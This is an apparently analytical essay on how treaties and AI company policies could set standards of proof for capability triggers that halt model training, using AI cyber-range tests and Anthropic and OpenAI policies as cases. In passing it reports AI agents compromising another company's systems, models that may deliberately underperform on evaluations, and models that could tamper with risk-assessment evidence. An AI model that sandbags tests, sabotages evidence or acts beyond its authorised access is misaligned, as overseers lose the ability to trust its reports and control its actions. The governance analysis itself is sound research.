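In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Software monitored the model's inputs and outputs and blocked a narrow range of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that would let a thief run it.

Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 could help anyone build such a weapon. The company wrote in its announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

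Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time called for this caution. It allowed a model to be released if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the company had put the stricter safeguards in place. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, was released under the first condition. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without deciding whether it had passed the threshold. The company did rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection above that, so a rule-out standard can be met.

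OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level it defined as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The agent had scored about the same as older models on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, so higher scores don't explain the decision (*ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*). OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could provide such help and calls the decision precautionary. OpenAI gave the same reason, in almost the same words, when it released GPT-5 (OpenAI's *GPT-5*). *Risky Business*, from NTI, a group that works on nuclear and biological security, recommends this approach to other developers.

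Both companies in effect applied a rule-out standard, under which anyone who thought the model harmless had to prove it. Anthropic had already written this default into its policy. OpenAI had defined "High" as an ability the model has, but chose to act without proof that the model had it. A less cautious management could have waited for definitive evidence before acting and still claimed to follow OpenAI's definition.

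Neither company set a numerical probability threshold. If Anthropic's testers had put the chance of a dangerous ability at 5%, they could not have determined from the phrase "sufficiently far away" whether to apply the safeguards. The burden of proof was also unusual because the same company had to show that the model was harmless and judge whether the evidence was convincing.

### Why caution was affordable

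The safeguards were much less burdensome than a halt. Anthropic expected its monitoring software to add only moderate computing costs and to block some legitimate questions by mistake. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had also started building the protections before any model needed them.

Suppose missing a weapons capability is 100 times as harmful as applying the safeguards needlessly. The break-even formula then gives a threshold of 1/101, or about 1%, for applying them, so a rule-out standard is the obvious choice. If halting training needlessly is 20 times as harmful as applying the safeguards needlessly, the threshold for a halt is 20/120, or about 17%. The companies' decisions in 2025 are therefore good evidence that developers will accept a rule-out standard for extra safeguards, but much weaker evidence that they would accept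 one for a halt.

Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. By July 2026 it had promised in its policy to maintain or improve them. The change is reasonable, since later models were more capable, but a state that accepts a "temporary" precaution under a rule-out standard should expect it to last.

### When the tests stop ruling things out

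A test can rule out an ability only if it would probably have revealed that ability. Suppose experts think there is a 30% chance that a model has an ability, and their test would detect it 80% of the time if it were there. If the model fails the test, the chance falls to about 8%, which meets a standard requiring 90% confidence that the model lacks the ability. If the test would detect the ability only half the time, the chance falls to about 18%, which does not meet the standard. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, although it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

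On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it said that "confidently ruling out" the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on assessments that were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work, which it would otherwise have had to do only if the model had crossed the threshold.

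Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a developer whose model reaches a threshold should make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. The developer still bears the burden of proof, but it can now accept that a model has a dangerous ability and argue that its safeguards will contain it.

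The policy doesn't define "strong". Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and it would prefer third parties to judge the arguments. It also wants countries to harmonize their "standards of evidence", but doesn't propose any. The policy does roughly grade how much proof it expects. The argument can be fairly simple while sabotage by an AI system is merely plausible, but "very high evidentiary standards" should apply once models do much of the research behind the risk assessment and could tamper with the evidence.

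Anthropic's threshold for automated research is much more precise. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed and it is "plausible" that automation is substantially responsible. This capability trigger includes a low standard of proof, since the company does not have to show that automation is probably responsible, but the standard applies only to the cause of the speedup.

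OpenAI has meanwhile made a positive finding. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, it announced that it believed its new model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the first model it had put there. One of two ways to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and taken full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. It had also used two previously unknown flaws during a test on a browser's code.

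These systems are arguably too few to count as "many", and OpenAI did not say how confident it was. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks but did not stop all work on the model, and it then concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Earlier, it had paused some training for two weeks, but it did so because its AI agents had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, rather than because of an estimate of what Astra could do.

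### Was the network defended?

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes a test that closely resembles the hypothetical network clause. The two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Unlike the designers of many such exercises, AISI had not planted a way in.

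*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test on the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. The models started on a connected machine with no passwords. They had to gain control of the research section's Windows computers by recovering a scrambled form of its administrator's password. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

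If a state asked the expert panel to order a halt based on this report, the running example would become a real case, and the panel would have to compare the test with each part of the clause.

| Words of the clause | Evidence for a halt | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| "an existing model" | Both models exist | The testers had disabled the safeguards that public versions have |
| "can" | Success in every completed run | A mistake in the router's settings gave the models extra access |
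| "take over" | Control of the research section | The goal did not include the other two sections |
| "a defended company network" | Hardened systems and automated protection on each computer | No security staff or AI defenders responded, and some Windows protections were off |
| "without human help" | The models received only an objective | Nothing substantial |

The objection about safeguards is weak if the clause concerns what a model can do, since a thief or a careless developer could remove the safeguards. The router is a better objection, because its faulty settings let the models pretend to be inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The models may have been able to break into those machines too, but the test can't show whether they could.

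The hardest word in the clause to apply is "defended". The simulated network had better security than the one AISI used in April, but nobody was monitoring it, and real security staff might notice an intruder and disconnect the machine. It also lacked the cloud services, real users and old software found on most company networks, and it isn't obvious whether those would help or hinder an attacker. However, AISI noted that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. The clause could cover better tools and a larger budget, but not human guidance.

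Invented numbers can show how much the estimate depends on the definition of "defended." Suppose the panel thinks there is a 90% chance that the models would have succeeded with the router set up correctly, and a 72% chance that they would then have beaten live defenders. Multiplying these gives the familiar 65%, which is too low for clear and convincing evidence. If "defended" includes networks with only automated protection, the second condition no longer applies and the estimate is 90%, which is roughly enough for the criminal standard. The definition therefore moves the estimate by 25 points, as much as the difference between requiring 50% and requiring 75%, yet the two sides could argue for months over the required percentage and overlook the definition.

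The panel could also work out which test to run next. If AISI repaired the router and the models still succeeded every time, the first figure would rise to nearly 100%, but the total would reach only 72%. A trial against live defenders would be more useful. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organization RAND, recommends such trials because tests on passive networks may soon be too easy to reveal differences between models.

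Other tests can give different results. The testing company Irregular, working with OpenAI, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, or 38% (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns a single network, because Irregular's test covers a large set of problems of varying difficulty. But unless the treaty specified which tests count, a government that wanted a halt would cite the single-network result, and a government that opposed one would cite Irregular's.

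### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The word "can" is also ambiguous because a model may succeed on some attempts and fail on others. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's earlier, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. But if people were actively defending the network, the first failure might alert them and prevent a second attempt.

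GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on the harder network, succeeding in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Twelve runs still leave some doubt, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about 5% of the time. More runs would reduce that doubt but would not show how the model would fare against defenders.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the difference between occasional and consistent success on everyday problems, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Their benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. A question qualified only if some model had already got it wrong, and a group stayed in only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. The researchers gave 18 models six tries at each question and calculated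 several scores from the results:

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| At least one correct answer in 16 tries, four on each variant | 100% |
| Correct on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Correct on all 16 tries | 86% on average |

If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Requiring every answer to be correct can also turn small differences between models into large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and about 29 points behind under that requirement.

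These percentages don't measure hacking ability, and most of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. But any capability trigger would require a choice between the measures. If the treaty had required success "90% of the time", the same five models would have passed on single tries, but their average would have fallen short if the panel had required consistency. The first row of the table is the natural measure for a weapon that an attacker needs to build only once. A single-try score against alert defenders would be better for an intrusion that ends at the first alarm. A standard of proof doesn't settle this choice, because it specifies how sure the panel must be of a success rate, not which rate is high enough.

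### Rewriting the commitment

In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

The policy explains this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

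The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demand for a "strong argument" is in the second group, which the company says it can't commit to unconditionally. It has promised to follow these recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it considered this appropriate, though that gives outsiders much less assurance than a duty to pause would.

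The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken a promise, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. They asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not keep one.

Anthropic's reasoning about competition is plausible, but the company knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A commitment to pause is most valuable when pausing would set the company back the most, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to withdraw it. The pressure may have grown as dangerous abilities became harder to rule out, since the old policy would have required more safeguards on the basis of less certain evidence. But Anthropic said it dropped the pause because of competition, so a more precise standard of proof would probably not have preserved the commitment.

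Smaller changes can matter too. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stricter protections, it amended a footnote about which thieves its security measures had to stop. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone a state had compromised. Anthropic published the change and called it a minor revision, but a company can also use such revisions to loosen a requirement it can't meet in time.

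Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy, five of them in 2026. Frequent revision has advantages when the science moves this fast, and Anthropic publishes the differences between versions. It has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic can make these changes without the agreement of a rival developer or a foreign government.

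A treaty would make such a change harder, because one party could not normally rewrite the trigger clause alone. It would also weaken Anthropic's argument for dropping the pause, since competitors in the member states would have to halt as well. But the argument would still apply if an important AI power stayed out of the treaty or left it.

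## What fixed wording does for predictability and against manipulation

No treaty in the seven cases expresses its standard of proof as a percentage. Most leave the standard out or use a phrase the negotiators did not define.

| Case | Wording about proof | Who finds the facts | Did anyone define the standard? | Did outcomes become predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | None in the Statute; the judges require "fully conclusive" evidence of the gravest charges | Judges | No | Not very; the formula stayed the same while the judges' use of evidence changed |
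| International Criminal Court and claims commissions | Court: several standards, stricter as the consequences grow; commissions: usually left to later rules | Prosecutor and judges; commissioners | Not phrase by phrase, but the Rome Statute ranks them | Somewhat at the Court, where appeal judges corrected an excessive standard; too early to tell for Ukraine |
| World Trade Organization | "Sufficient scientific evidence" for health measures; deference to "permissible" readings in dumping cases | National authorities, then panels | The tribunals did, case by case | Partly for health measures; not for the United States on zeroing |
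| Deep-sea mining | "Substantial evidence" of a risk of serious harm | The Authority's Council, with expert advice | No | Untested |
| Arms control | Numerical limits, votes and notices; OPCW staff chose "reasonable grounds" | Governments or agency staff | Only the OPCW's staff did | The procedures did; disputes over evidence and authority continued |
| Draft AI treaties | Silence, or words such as "credible" and "indicates" | Agencies, national institutes or governments | No | Untested |
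| AI companies' frameworks | "Sufficiently far away" from a threshold; later "a strong argument" | The company | No | For extra safeguards in 2025, roughly; the companies can rewrite the text |

The cases differ in much more than their wording, so the last column can't show what the wording caused. For example, the International Criminal Court has appeal judges and the International Court of Justice doesn't. But having other standards to compare a phrase with clearly helped. The Rome Statute contains stricter standards than "reasonable grounds", whereas the seabed convention has no other standard to compare with "substantial evidence", and after more than forty years nobody can say how much evidence that phrase requires.

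### Settling the content before or after

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) calls a law a "rule" if lawmakers settle its content in advance, as with a speed limit, and a "standard" if judges supply its content afterwards, as with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. By these definitions, a treaty that requires a 75% probability contains a rule, while a treaty that doesn't specify a level of proof leaves a standard for the panel to fill in. A requirement of "clear and convincing evidence" falls somewhere between the two.

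Rules usually take more work to create than standards, because lawmakers have to work out the details. Standards usually take more work to use, because people must predict what a judge will decide and the judge must decide it. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires.

Governments would negotiate a number once, but an unclear standard would cause problems for developers and panels every time they used the treaty. Developers would have to consider the clause whenever they planned a large training run or decided what to test. They would use it far more often than a panel, which might make a formal finding only once in several years. The rarity of formal findings is therefore a weak reason to leave the standard open.

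Parties can also learn very late what a standard requires. Amos points out in *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD* (2026) that the judgment against Myanmar took seven years. A developer that waited that long to learn how much proof a panel required would have trained several generations of models by then.

### The case for a written standard

The argument for a fixed standard of proof is that it lets the parties plan, lets someone correct mistakes, and stops the body making the finding from changing the standard to suit the accused.

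How well the parties can plan depends on which standard of proof they choose. If the answers in the survey of 124 American judges followed a bell curve, roughly 98% of the judges would order a halt at 65% under the balance of probabilities, 82% under reasonable grounds and 21% under clear and convincing evidence. A developer could therefore predict a judge's vote almost every time under the balance of probabilities, but would be wrong about one time in five under either of the other standards. An international panel would probably vary more, because its members would not share a legal tradition.

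Kaplow (2012) suspects in *Burden of Proof* that lawyers are attracted to 50% largely because it is an obvious place to settle, since the only other such numbers are 0% and 100%. That is a poor reason to think 50% is the best threshold for a halt, but a number that people from different legal systems converge on unprompted is useful for predictability.

Even this standard has more than one reading. Cheng (2013) argues in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* that the American version is a ratio between the probabilities of competing explanations, not a fixed threshold of 50%. Suppose a panel sees a 45% chance that a model can take over a defended company network, a 30% chance that live defenders would stop it and a 25% chance that it would fail even without them. The first explanation is more likely than either alternative but falls short of 50%. The panel could order a halt if it compared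 that explanation with each alternative separately, but not if it used a fixed threshold. Negotiators can prevent this ambiguity by writing "a probability above 50%" into the clause.

The cases support the premise that a written standard helps parties plan only where the words have a settled meaning and the parties know how the fact-finder will treat the evidence. The United States had no written standard when it attacked Iranian oil platforms. Mining companies have had one since 1982 but are hardly better off. Myanmar and The Gambia agreed on the wording of the standard, yet six of the fifteen judges thought the evidence did not meet it.

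The premise that a written standard helps correct mistakes has better support. In the Bashir case, the appeal judges were able to reverse the pre-trial judges because the Rome Statute ranks its standards of proof. In the Gbagbo case, the appeal judges had no written test to enforce.

Correction can be slow, though. In the Bashir case, the genocide warrant came sixteen months after the mistake. After a mistaken refusal to halt, a developer could use that time to train a much stronger model. A mistaken halt of the same length would be expensive. A treaty that allows appeals therefore needs a rule for what happens to the training during the appeal.

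A written standard of proof stays fixed only if those who apply it can't change the text. Anthropic could replace its own policy, and a two-thirds vote can change the Ukraine commission's evidence rules, but the judges who apply the Rome Statute can't amend it.

Kaplow adds that a fixed and demanding standard protects a government's opponents when it uses the courts against them, concentrating its resources on a few people and perhaps fabricating evidence. He thinks this may help explain why American criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. But such cases are hard to tell from honest ones in advance, and if the threshold is high in every case, officials prosecuting real corruption will also lose more often.

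A government might try to halt a rival's training by exaggerating the danger. A 90% standard of proof would make that difficult, but the clause would also fail to trigger in many cases where the danger was real. Keeping the accusing government off the panel, as the Ukraine convention does for some votes, protects the rival with fewer missed triggers.

### The case for leaving it open

Supporters of flexibility reply that nobody can foresee what AI systems will be able to do, that one standard can't suit every consequence, and that tribunals reinterpret words anyway.

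Nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance, which is a reason to keep the list of capabilities open. A panel could still apply a fixed 50% standard to an ability that the negotiators never imagined. New capabilities matter to the standard only when they change how harmful a missed trigger would be relative to a false halt. For example, if negotiators chose 50% for network attacks and a later model might be able to design a pandemic, they would probably want a lower threshold for pandemic design.

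States have usually dealt with this kind of uncertainty in other ways. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a 2016 book by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, draws on a random sample of 234 treaties and other agreements. About 96% of them contain some form of flexibility, such as an end date or a right to withdraw. More than 80% of the economic agreements have an end date. Negotiators could likewise write a number into an AI treaty and require the parties to reconsider it every two years.

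The objection about consequences is stronger. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow distinguishes law that punishes past acts from law that permits or prevents future ones, such as licensing, merger control and injunctions. A capability trigger belongs in the second group. For these decisions, as in the break-even formula, the best threshold depends on how the possible harm compares with the benefits. An examiner should be more certain that a driver is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary licence.

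His analysis also undermines gravity scaling. Kaplow observes that high stakes, which lawyers often cite to justify a demanding standard, also make a mistaken acquittal worse. He compares this with medicine, where it would be absurd to leave ten sick patients untreated to spare one healthy patient surgery without considering the effects of the disease and the operation.

This supports having several written standards, as the Rome Statute does, rather than none. In his earlier article, Kaplow points out that how detailed a law is and when its content is decided are separate questions. Negotiators can add detail to make a rule fit more situations without leaving the decision to a judge.

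Graded standards create their own disputes over which grade applies. Suppose a treaty requires a 40% probability for a 90-day pause and 75% for a halt of a year or more. A panel that put the probability at 65% could not order the long halt, but it could order a pause and renew it three times, stopping work for almost a year. Gbagbo's long detention shows the same danger, so graded standards need a limit on the total length of the milder measure.

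Another point in *Burden of Proof* gives flexibility more support. Kaplow notes that regulators who decide about future conduct often weigh harms and benefits openly instead of applying a standard such as the balance of probabilities. An AI panel could do the same and choose a threshold for each model. But a drug regulator works for one government, which can change its instructions. Treaty panel members would come from countries that stood to lose very different amounts from a halt, so they would have to repeat the negotiators' argument about harms and benefits at every finding.

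The main evidence that tribunals reinterpret fixed wording anyway comes from the WTO, where the Appellate Body gave the American sentence on deference almost no effect. But because the sentence was in the text, the arbitrators in the frozen fries case could still apply it. An unwritten understanding would have been much harder to revive. The sentence also used the word "permissible", which gives a tribunal more room for reinterpretation than "above 50%" would.

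The American grievance over that sentence points to a risk of writing the standard down. A government that was never promised a standard of proof would have less reason to feel cheated by a finding.

### Vagueness as the price of agreement

Negotiators sometimes choose unclear words because clear ones would prevent an agreement. When states in the Americas drafted their human rights convention, they argued at length about the right to life. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, they reached agreement only by adding "in general" before "from the moment of conception".

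In *(Im)precision and reservations*, Koremenos (2016) reports that only 2% of the economic agreements in the sample use vague language, compared with almost 40% of the human rights agreements. She argues that the difference comes from the number of states involved and the problems they are trying to solve, rather than from governments taking human rights treaties less seriously. An AI treaty with a few members might therefore support more precise wording than one open to every country.

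*What's Left Out and Why?* (Koremenos 2012) gives three reasons why a treaty may lack a provision. The parties may not need it, another provision may serve the same purpose, or the parties may have left it out deliberately, understanding that it would apply informally. All three can explain a missing standard of proof. A treaty that bans training above a set amount of computation has less need for one. A vote can replace one in practice, as in the nuclear test-ban treaty. Governments may also prefer to put off arguing about proof until they know whom the finding would affect.

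Koremenos tested the idea of deliberate omission using provisions for punishing violations. Of the 234 agreements, 14 lacked these provisions even though a statistical model predicted they would have them. The members of those 14 agreements tended to differ more politically. On a 100-point democracy index, the gap between the two most different members averaged 62 points, compared with 29 in the other agreements. A second democracy index gave a similar result, but a third did not, and differences in how members voted at the United Nations were not significant.

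The evidence is thin because it rests on 14 agreements and concerns punishment, not proof. Her explanation of who might benefit is still relevant. Governments can more easily treat a violation by a like-minded state as minor when the treaty has no written penalty. They could be similarly lenient when a friendly state's model approached the trigger if the treaty had no written standard of proof.

She also cites Randall Stone's view that informal arrangements mainly serve powerful states, while formal rules protect weak ones. If he is right, leaving out the standard would benefit the countries with the most influence over the panel, probably those with the most capable models. Koremenos's own data do not confirm Stone's view for the United States. Agreements that included the United States were slightly more likely to have written punishments, though the difference was not statistically significant.

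Flexibility is less open to this kind of favouritism when the treaty spells it out. *The Continent of International Law* describes how negotiators attach conditions, such as a notice period or a requirement to get approval, to escape and withdrawal clauses so that states can't use them opportunistically. Negotiators could attach similar conditions to a power to depart from the usual standard of proof.

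### Five routes of manipulation

Finke expects some companies to try to artificially satisfy a trigger clause's condition for relaxing a limit, and other people to try to keep the limit in place. For example, if a treaty relaxed its restrictions after a period without AI accidents, somebody who wanted to keep them could cause an accident. Finke also warns that nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that withstands such manipulation. A fixed standard of proof would help against some of these efforts but make others easier.

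Developers who know where a limit is can aim just under it. If a treaty requires a halt once a model takes control of eight of ten standard networks, a developer can stop training when the model reaches seven. This is lawful, and if the limit is in the right place, it is also what the treaty intends. A numerical standard of proof is harder to aim under, because a developer controls its training but not the probability that panel members assign. Fixing the standard of proof therefore adds only slightly to this risk, most of which comes from a numerical limit on the capability itself.

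*Withholding or selecting evidence.* A fixed standard does more harm here, because a developer that knows the panel needs 50% also knows roughly how much doubt to create. It might test a model on twenty networks and submit only the ten results where the model did worst. An accusing government can likewise cite only the most alarming test. The treaty can limit this by requiring developers to register tests before running them and to submit every result. Models may also deliberately underperform on tests. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) lists this among the open problems of model evaluation. No standard of proof can prevent it, but a panel that suspects underperformance should be less confident in a reassuring result.

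Fixing the standard of proof does not directly prevent disputes over the test method. As with the seismic formula for nuclear tests, governments could agree on the threshold and still cite whichever hacking test suited them. A fixed standard may even intensify such disputes, because the parties would have fewer other things to argue about. Having the panel choose its tests before anyone knows the results would help more.

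A fixed standard makes it harder for a government to change a panel's decision by influencing appointments. Suppose all nine members of a panel put the chance of a dangerous capability at 65% and decide by simple majority. The treaty sets no standard, so five members privately require 50% and four require 75%, and the halt passes by five votes to four. If a government then gets one of the five replaced by somebody who requires 75%, the halt fails, although nobody has changed their view of the evidence. If the treaty sets the standard at "above 50%", all nine should vote for the halt. To block it, the government would need five members willing to put the chance at 50% or less and to defend that estimate in writing. A clear standard doesn't help, however, if a government can keep the seats empty, as the United States has done at the WTO.

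A fixed standard does little to stop a panel from changing its assessment while keeping the formula, and can even conceal the change. According to Marko Milanovic on EJIL: Talk!, the International Court of Justice did this in the Myanmar case. The judges may have had good reasons, but a panel could do the same under political pressure.

Such a change is easiest to miss in the starting estimate. Suppose certain test results are six times as likely from a model that has an ability as from one that lacks it. A panel member who thought beforehand that 10% of such models had the ability should now put the chance at 40%, and one who thought 30% had it should put the chance at 72%. The two would vote differently even though they agree about the tests and the 50% standard.

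Kaplow argues that ignoring starting estimates would seriously harm decisions about future conduct, though courts are often uneasy about using them. A doctor reading a test result has to consider how common the disease is. A treaty could require members to publish their starting estimates alongside their final ones, which would at least show where they disagreed.

### When a developer refuses access

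Suppose the treaty requires a halt to training if the probability that a model can take over a defended company network is above 50%, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants the halt. A developer has tested its model against its own security staff and kept the logs. If the panel saw them, it would put the probability at 65% and order the halt. But the developer refuses access. From the public tests alone, the panel puts the probability at 45%, so training continues.

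The refusal prevented a halt because the standard lies between 45% and 65%. If the standard had been 75%, the panel would not have ordered a halt even with the logs. Under a rule-out standard with a 10% threshold, it would have ordered one without them.

An *adverse-inference rule* allows or requires a finder of fact to treat a refusal to provide evidence as evidence against the party that refused. *Corfu Channel* allowed freer inferences against a state with exclusive control, but gave no measure of how much freer. A panel could measure this by estimating how much more likely a developer is to refuse when its model has the ability than when it doesn't.

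The estimate of 45% means odds of 45 to 55. If developers with a dangerous model refuse three times as often as those with a harmless one, a refusal raises the odds to 135 to 55, a probability of about 71%. The table assumes that 60% of developers with a dangerous model would refuse and varies the rate for those with a harmless one.

| Developers with a harmless model who would refuse | Estimate after the refusal | Halt if the standard is above 50%? | Halt if it is 75%? |
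|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | No | No |
| 40% | 55% | Yes | No |
| 20% | 71% | Yes | No |
| 10% | 83% | Yes | Yes |

The first row shows that the rule is weak when harmless developers refuse just as often, because a refusal then reveals nothing. They may have good reason to refuse, since logs can contain trade secrets and a government may not want foreigners to see how a model attacks its networks. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that the openness a state needs to prove compliance may also make it less secure.

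They propose a data centre that both sides have checked, where software could examine sensitive material without revealing it. If a developer refuses even this, secrecy is a much less convincing excuse, and the panel can infer more from the refusal. The rule also gives developers with harmless models a reason to open their logs, because refusing counts against them. A larger share of those who still refuse will therefore have something to hide, which could move the panel from the second row of the table to the last.

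Shifting the burden of proof to the developer would not be enough. The developer would have to show a probability above 50% that its model lacked the ability. If the probability that the model has the ability is 45%, the probability that it lacks it is 55%, so the developer could refuse access and still win. A stricter rule would have the panel presume that the model has the ability until the developer provides the logs. The developer would then never gain by refusing, even if its refusal revealed nothing about the model.

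The presumption would cause more mistaken halts. If refusals are not evidence either way, 55% of the halts ordered at this estimate would be mistaken. A hostile government could also provoke a refusal by demanding material that it knew the developer could never release. Only the panel should therefore be able to request material, and it should have to specify what it needs and accept a secure way of examining it. With those limits, a developer whose model was harmless could end the halt by providing the logs.

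An adverse-inference rule also works better if the treaty states the standard of proof. A panel member who privately required 90% confidence would vote against a halt at 71%, even if the rule freely allowed inferences from the developer's refusal. A developer that suspected the panel had several such members might decide that refusing was still worth the risk.

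## Five ways to write the clause and who would resist each

Negotiators could leave the standard of proof out of the clause, set a single standard, set graded standards, reverse the burden of proof, or put the standard in an annex that the parties can amend. Governments and companies have so far argued mainly about whether to have international limits on AI, not about how much proof those limits should require. We can therefore only infer which wording they would resist from what they have said about having limits.

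### What governments and companies have said

The United States has rejected international control of AI. In February 2026 the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) listed "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of an official's speech. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly he would not accept a "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) reports that he had earlier called the existential threat from AI a "hoax".

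A week after the speech, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight: internal controls, a company team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that his adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the accord but called it only "a start".

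The same administration has acted against particular models at home. In June it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company strengthened their security, Fortune (2026) reported on 4 August. An executive order that month set out plans for classified tests and up to 30 days of government access before a release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). The administration finished a voluntary framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it, a decision that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling".

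Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators asked for a formal agreement with China on developing and testing frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

China's likely position is harder to infer. Brookings (2026), an American research institute, described a widening divide between the two countries over AI governance in the summer of 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another American institute, calls China's domestic regime of compulsory registration and testing a "flexible and constantly evolving system". This shows how China regulates its own companies, but not how much proof it would want from an international panel.

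The President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September. Twenty other states and the European Commission signed it, but the United States and China did not. The call asks UN members to explore a new institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is close to a capability trigger, but its only consequence is a meeting, and the call does not specify who would decide that a threshold had been crossed or how sure they must be.

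Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They agreed on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" and common ways to evaluate models. The developers also promised mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training, but the declaration does not set a capability level at which anyone must use them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA criticised the text as weak. The declaration's closest equivalent to a standard of proof is in its protection for whistleblowers who raise concerns "on reasonable grounds".

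Companies are divided too. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported Amodei's September call to slow down, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the fears overblown. Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House accord but not the Paris Declaration. By December, Amodei's proposals for legislation had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

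### How a party's place in the race changes its interest

The network clause stops the training of models stronger than the one that triggered it. If the leader's model triggers the clause, the leader must stop at once, but a follower can keep training until it catches up. So the two will want different standards of proof even if they agree about the danger.

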